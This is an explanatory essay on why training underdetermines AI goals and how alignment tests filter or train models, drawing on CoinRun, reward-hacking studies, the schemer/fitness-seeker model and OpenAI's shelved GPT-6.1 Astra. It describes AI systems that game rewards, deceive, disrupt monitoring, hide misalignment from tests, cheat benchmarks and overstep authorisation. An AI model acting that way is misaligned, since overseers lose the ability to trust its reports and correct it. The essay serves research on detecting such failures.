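*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors earns the same reward in these mazes as one that looks for red things, but the two would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

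Probability theory makes the point more precise. For two goals A and B,

P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)].

If both goals produce the same behaviour, the first ratio on the right is 1, so a goal that was ten times as likely as the other before the tests is still ten times as likely after a million perfect scores.

Sometimes the environment contains information that would distinguish two goals, but selection cannot use it. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that values light and one that values pressing the button both press it as often as they can, so they get the same score.

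The argument assumes that the system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the word only for systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by some internal standard, and they call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimizer. A trained network may instead have only a collection of habits, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without pursuing a goal. A weaker version of the argument still applies to such a network, because different habits can get the same score and lead to different behaviour in other situations.

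The argument also does not show that a wrong goal is likely or harmful. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to go further. It defines the training-compatible goal set as every goal consistent with the training rewards, and assumes that the agent learns one of them. It then proves that an agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid being shut down. But this result depends on how probable each compatible goal is, which the training rewards do not determine.

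### Human evolution and its critics

The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but few people care how common their genes are. Most care about food, comfort, company and sex, which used to lead to surviving children. People can now have these things and decide not to have children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting, for example, that humans evolved a taste for sweet food and then invented calorie-free sweeteners.

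Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why selection might produce such substitute goals. First, substitutes require less thought, whereas a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Second, substitutes are easier to specify, because early humans could feel pain but could not observe DNA. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

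In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that evolution and AI training work too differently for one to be evidence about the other. Natural selection chose among genomes, and each genome built a brain that then learned for a lifetime without further correction from evolution. Training adjusts the learned network itself at every step. Pope mainly disputes a claim about capabilities, that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their training as human civilisation outgrew evolution, but the difference he describes matters for goals as well.

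*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one event in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence for everything else. If it did, people would have to give up most comparisons with past cases. Pope replied in a comment under the *Response* that similar-looking cases are not evidence about each other if their causes are different. He imagines a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps, and says its accidents would not be evidence about ordinary carmakers.

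Pope's objection doesn't affect the first premise, because the score in AI training still depends only on what the network does. But the objection does weaken the evolutionary evidence for the second premise. Evolution may have produced substitute goals partly because it had to work through genes, and training has no such limit. Hubinger and colleagues noted this difference themselves and called DNA an "information funnel".

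Pope's objection is strongest for methods that change weights directly, such as evolution strategies. A search over architectures or learning algorithms is closer to natural selection, because the network learns after the search has designed it. An agent that keeps adding to its memory after selection also resembles a brain that learns during its lifetime. Even if Pope's objection is right, the human case still shows that selection can produce a mind with goals other than what it was selected for, but not how often AI training would do so.

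*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a different objection, that the many goals that fit the training behaviour are not all equally likely. Language models learn from human text first, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their goals. However, the essay acknowledges that a model can also understand honesty without valuing it.

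### Belyaev's foxes

Animal breeding is a closer comparison in one respect, because people chose the trait and recorded the results. In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. According to *Human Social Evolution*, he started with farm foxes whose ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years. Most reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression. The researchers bred from roughly the tamest 10% of each generation, and after several generations the foxes approached people willingly.

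The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and legs, and different coat patterns, and they mated more often and less seasonally. Selection can change traits that nobody scored if the same genes or hormones influence both those traits and the scored one. *Being a Dog* reports much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the tame foxes, which could make them less fearful and also affect other parts of the body. Another hypothesis concerns the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that develops into pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands.

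Biologists still disagree about what causes the domestication syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* rejects both tameness and the neural crest as the explanation. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common set of domestication traits problematic. It also traces the Russian foxes to Canadian farm animals that had beautiful fur and could breed in captivity, so some of the unusual traits may be older than Belyaev's experiment.

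The foxes' tame behaviour also does not reveal what changed inside them. The paper on reproductive disruption lists several proposed explanations for tameness in domestic animals: less fear, less aggression, a stronger social bond, and poorer hearing and eyesight. Any of these could improve a fox's reaction to the glove.

Selection can also change behaviour while leaving many motives unchanged. A review of farmed animals, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, describes an experiment with red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens. Birds selected for less fear of humans became calmer and more tolerant, but were as motivated to perch and dust-bathe as before.

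### Muir's hens

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, explain why breeding from the best individual hens can make the next generation worse. A hen may survive well in a crowded cage partly because she is aggressive, and hens that peck each other's feathers can kill and eat their cage-mates. If A_D is the effect of her genes on her own survival and A_S their effect on each of the other n − 1 hens in the cage, her total breeding value is

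A_D + (n − 1) · A_S.

Suppose a hen's genes add 20 days to her own life and take 5 days from each of eight cage-mates. Their total effect is 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 days. A breeder who looks only at individual survival would choose her, and her genes would shorten the flock's average life.

This has happened in experiments. When researchers selected individual flour beetles for larger populations, the next generation's population was smaller. In quail kept in groups of 16 unrelated birds, selecting individuals for weight slightly reduced it.

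William Muir, one of the review's co-authors, selected hens by group instead. He housed each rooster's daughters together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% within a few generations. Aggression no longer helped a hen become a parent if it killed her sisters. Housing related hens together also mattered, because a cage's average is then a better guide to each hen's genes.

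Muir changed the selection environment so that aggressive hens no longer scored as well as peaceful ones, which made the second premise false for that pair of traits. He did not have to measure the hens' motives to do this. But low mortality does not show why the hens survived. Ellen and colleagues note that cannibalism depends on the genes of both the attacker and the victim, so the hens may have become less aggressive, better at surviving attacks, or both.

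### An agent that ignored the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an AI agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end.

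The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training and was probably easier to learn. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, not evolution, but the three premises apply equally to both because both reward behaviour.

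Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that always ignores the coin loses at most 2% of its reward in such training. That difference was enough here, but it might be too small for a search that compares noisy scores. A maze task needed much more variety in training. The researchers placed a piece of cheese within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

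Others have confirmed the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere. The method in *CoinRun* (2023) corrected the goal by letting the agent keep learning, without rewards, in the changed levels. The first remedy requires developers to know which feature might mislead the agent, and the second requires examples of the new environment.

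### Wider misbehaviour after reward hacking

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal. When the reward has a loophole, learning to exploit it can also affect behaviour on other tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that language models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

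In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment by training four open models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 artificial documents, and the prompts did not mention the loopholes.

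In the first version, all four models learned to exploit the loopholes in most runs. In the second, only the two Olmo models did, and they then behaved as follows:

| Run | Misbehaviour, average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

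The averages depend heavily on one test. In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Both runs of each model learned to exploit the tasks in training, but their behaviour elsewhere differed considerably, as the underdetermination argument predicts.

It is less certain that learning the exploits caused the misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks without the loopholes. Compared with these models, the increase in misbehaviour was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model also misbehaved slightly more than before. In two of the four models, the artificial documents increased misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompts, one model misbehaved less after learning the exploits.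 They conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently but wider misbehaviour did not.

The simplest countermeasure is to close the loopholes, though developers have to find them first. Inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested, leaves the loopholes open but tells the model during training to exploit them. A model that follows instructions can then score as well as one that ignores instructions, so training no longer favours disobedience. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that this helps a model with aligned motives score close to the maximum. If the model keeps using exploits after developers remove the instruction, that is evidence of misalignment.

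### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives training will favour. It asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names three main types:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
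- Schemers have some other long-term goal and want to be selected because influence after training would help them achieve it.
- Kludges combine many narrower motives that together earn a high score, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training, exploiting loopholes whenever doing so increases reward, so reward hacking alone is not enough to identify a model's type. Outside training, a schemer might disable oversight to gain power, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out a complicated plan unlike anything it had done before.

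If the types score equally, the outcome depends on which type the starting model and the training method make more likely. Redwood Research calls these tendencies "implicit priors". One such prior is simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies to every task, so training may reinforce it more often than a narrow motive. Schemers also need extra reasoning about why selection serves their long-term goal. If that reasoning never affects behaviour in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

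The simplicity argument may be weaker than it looks. A model that wants a high score still has to learn how to write a parser or answer a medical question, so a fitness-seeker needs nearly all the same skills as a kludge.

Small differences in score can outweigh the prior over a long period of selection, but the relative shares of motives that score equally still depend on the prior. Suppose a population starts with 90% kludges, 9% fitness-seekers and 1% schemers. If all score equally, these shares stay the same on average. If kludges instead leave 1% fewer copies per round than the others, fitness-seekers outnumber them by about 15 to 1 after 500 rounds. Fitness-seekers still outnumber schemers by 9 to 1, because the two score equally.

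Estimates of these priors rest mostly on informal arguments. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks the most likely models are those that seek reward only for the current task, because reinforcement learning favours them. But the priors from earlier training might favour models that also seek later rewards, and such models could survive if selection against them is weak.

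### Testing for motives

To test the model's predictions, developers need situations in which the three types would behave differently. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about reward for the current task should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. A schemer should decline in order to be deployed, and so should an influence-seeker, a fitness-seeker that values deployment more than reward.

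A good result is therefore hard to interpret, because a well-behaved model would also decline. The test also fails if the model does not believe the offer, and training against the test could teach the model to disbelieve such offers. Developers can also keep some reliable measures of reward hacking out of training and use them only for checks. These could reveal that a model exploits loopholes, but not which motive is responsible. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly criticises existing methods for mostly describing what a model does in familiar situations instead of testing competing explanations of its behaviour.

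Even if a system's goals are identified correctly, they may later change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the model leaves out how an AI's motives change when it reflects on them, though this reflection may be the most important cause of those motives. It also points out that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment. AI systems that communicate with one another and keep lasting memories could similarly develop new motives after selection ends.

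## Using alignment tests to choose among trained models

An alignment test can help developers choose among models even if it cannot reveal a model's goals, as long as aligned models (those that do what their designers intend) pass it more often than misaligned ones. How much it helps depends on what developers do with a model that fails. They can discard it and train a new one (filtering), or they can train it until it passes.

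### Filtering and training with the same test

Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. Their test gives the right verdict 90% of the time on aligned and misaligned models alike. If they train 1,000 models with randomly chosen ideas, about 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. About 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with a probability of 50%. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule states:

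odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Here that is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. 18% of models pass, so developers have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developers change the training objective to penalize failing the test. If the test is easy to circumvent, a small change to the weights lets a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Training will probably find that change, though nobody can calculate exactly how training will change the weights. If it does, nearly all models pass, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the probability of alignment stays near 10%. Training a model against a monitor carries the same risk, since the model may learn to evade the monitor.

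Filtering in this example also relies on a fixed pass mark. If the ideas are independent, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many failed before it. Keeping the highest-scoring of many models is riskier, because a large batch may contain a rare misaligned model with a misleadingly high score, and this method would keep that model. Best-of-N with a flawed reward model carries the same risk.

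### Several tests

A second test can raise the probability further only if it catches misaligned models that the first one missed. The table uses the same 1,000 models. In the partly correlated case, half of the misaligned models that passed the first test also pass the second.

| Tests | Aligned models left | Misaligned models left | Probability of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
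| One | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two, partly correlated | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Two, fully correlated | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Filtering achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or a probability of about 2%. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality for the probability to exceed 50%.

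### Ideas that fail together

The calculation assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, most of a company's ideas come from the same people drawing on the same literature, and successive training runs may differ in only a few settings.

In the extreme case, either all the ideas work or none do. Suppose the chance that they all work is 10%. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. Developers who keep training until a model passes will always end up with one that does, but it will be aligned in only 10% of cases, the same as if they had not tested.

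Less extreme correlation does less damage. If the share of ideas that work is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, the average is again 10%, and filtering until a model passes gives an aligned model 38% of the time. The number of models that failed before one passed is therefore important evidence about whether that model is aligned, and developers should report it.

### When training on the test is better

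Training on a test can be better than filtering with it because training affects both factors in Bayes' rule. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but also teaches every misaligned model to pass. The test can then no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but each model has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% under filtering, and developers need not discard any. If training raises the share only to 30%, filtering is better.

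A large rise is most plausible early in training, because a weak model may be unable to pass alignment tests by deception, and the values it learns then may persist as it becomes more capable. Late in training, the same penalty may teach a capable model only to hide its misalignment. The calculation can't show whether values persist in this way, which is an empirical question.

Some tests become harmful when developers train on them. If models pass a test by admitting few mistakes, training on it may favour models that conceal their mistakes, so that honest models fail more often than dishonest ones. If 10% of the trained models are aligned, and half of the aligned models and all of the misaligned ones pass, choosing a model that passed lowers the probability of alignment from 10% to about 5%.

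Developers who can afford only one full training run have an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails the alignment test. They could release it anyway, but it would have only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

A reliable test may be more useful for comparing training methods on small, cheap runs. Suppose one of ten methods always produces aligned models and the others never do. If developers train five small models with each method, the chance of at least four passes is 92% for the good method and about 1 in 2,000 for each bad one. This works only if the test's errors are independent from run to run, because a method that regularly produces misaligned models that pass the test would also score well. Results on the small models must also predict how the method behaves on a large one.

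### How filtering turns into training

Filtering loses its advantage if developers keep modifying a failed model until it passes instead of discarding it. Suppose one small change in 1,000 makes a failed model aligned, while one in 100 hides its misalignment from the test. The first modified version to pass then has only a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being aligned. The result is about the same as if the developers had put the test into the training objective.

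Building new models from those that passed and testing them again can also give a worse result than filtering once. In the first example, half of the models that pass are misaligned. Suppose their descendants inherit whatever let them pass and always pass again, while aligned models still fail each test 10% of the time by chance. After ten more rounds of copying and testing, 35% of the aligned lineages are left, so aligned models make up 26% of the survivors, down from half.

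Inheritance can also happen through developers' choices. After seeing which models pass, they drop some ideas and try variants of others. This helps if the successful ideas produce aligned models, but it also directs effort towards ideas whose flaws the test misses. As with a reused test set, the risk is smaller if developers see only whether each model passed than if they see details of every failed question.

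### Anthropic's automated search

One large experiment used alignment tests to guide a search with inheritance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

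For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would write a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator would score the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. They shared their scores and code, so later methods could build on the best earlier ones.

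For each benchmark, the evaluator measured what fraction of the gap the new model had closed between the original model's score and a perfect score of 1. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks would get 50%, while one that closed 90% on one and 10% on the other would get 30%. If the score on even one benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero.

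The leading methods also improved the models on tests that had not guided the search. Each of the ten failures had a hidden benchmark, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. For each failure, the researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods, and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions the model under test. These audits played no part in the selection, and the chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

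This is good evidence that a search guided by tests can produce real improvements in behaviour. But the hidden benchmarks and the audits were designed to test for the same mechanism of failure as the original benchmarks, so we can learn little from the results about failures that nobody has defined. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

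All ten methods also lowered performance on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general abilities, but their samples were so small that a method could lose about 11 points and still pass.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had submitted ideas for. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the highest of so many noisy scores favours the agents.

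### One benchmark or several

The same experiment shows how much the improvements depended on having several different tests. One search scored the agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, the model got worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

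The researchers repeated this with three benchmarks for harmful requests and trained 453 models. Each team of agents improved the score on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero. The searches adapted to the test even though they never trained on its questions.

Even with several benchmarks, most of the improvement came well before the top of the ranking. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different positions in the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

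| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning method's result for deception does not differ significantly from the middling method's. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a developer choosing between two high-ranking methods would gain little from comparing their benchmark scores.

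A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three of its ranking, and it was a resubmission that scored higher by luck. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is reassuring only for similar agents.

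*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how developers could become wrongly confident that their next model is aligned, even without any cheating. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results can look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce this danger by replacing open-ended judgement with a score, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks represent the failure that matters.

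### Models that recognise a test

A misaligned model that recognises an evaluation can behave well until it ends. Suppose half of the misaligned models in the first example can do this, while the other half still pass only 10% of the time. A misaligned model then has a 55% chance of passing, and filtering raises the probability of alignment from 10% to just 15%. A second test doesn't help if the same models recognise it too, even if its other errors are independent. This is a special case of underdetermined goals, since the filter can separate only models that behave differently during the test.

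Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this in two larger searches, which ran for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. Both searches used the Petri audits as the score, so the audits were no longer an independent check. They therefore rejected models that showed more signs of recognising the audit than the original model. A judge rated these signs from 1 (none) to 10 (the model states unprompted that it is being tested). The original models averaged 1.000 and 1.002.

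Such low ratings are weak evidence that the models did not recognise the audits, because the judge could see only what a model wrote. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would also get a 1.

Another check in the same searches rejected many more models because they refused more harmless requests than the original did. The check was needed because a model can easily look safe by refusing requests. On the 32-billion-weight model, 69 of the 73 rejected candidates failed this check. The best of them scored 48.0 out of 100 on the search's combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted candidate. Without the check, the search would have chosen a model that was less useful and only partly safer. The researchers could prevent this because they had anticipated excessive refusal and knew how to measure it.

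In another search, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. These scores come from the kind of audit that guided the search, so they may overstate how close the two models are.

Tests of the same general trait can also give very different impressions of a model. OpenAI built one such test for *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, after its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

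The UK AI Security Institute, however, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two findings are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations, but they show that a perfect result on one test of staying within scope does not guarantee a perfect result on another.

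### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than its predecessor, could do more complex work alone and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes continued without permission or used outside tools when this could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

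Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Journal did not identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Jain described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work, as quoted in Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The trade-off makes sense because a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult has more chances to overstep its limits.

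The decision shows that a developer can reject a finished, more capable model because of its test results, which is the first step of filtering. Whether the process remains filtering depends on how OpenAI makes the next candidate. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the network it trained further to produce the finished version, for future GPT-6 models. The company is also investigating what caused the problems.

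If the problems came from the later training, starting again from the base model with a different method would discard them and produce a fairly independent candidate. If they came from the base model, other models trained from it could inherit them. If developers adjusted the later training until the two failed evaluations gave good results, they would be selecting for good results on those evaluations, so a pass would be weaker evidence than it would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra.

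OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in professional work and efficiency, but does not mention whether the model uses the earlier base or how it did on the two evaluations. Good results on those evaluations alone could mean that OpenAI found and removed the cause of the failures, or only that it learned how to make a model pass. Evaluations that had no influence on the new model's development would better distinguish between these explanations, especially if they tested honesty and authorisation in situations unlike those in which GPT-6.1 Astra failed.
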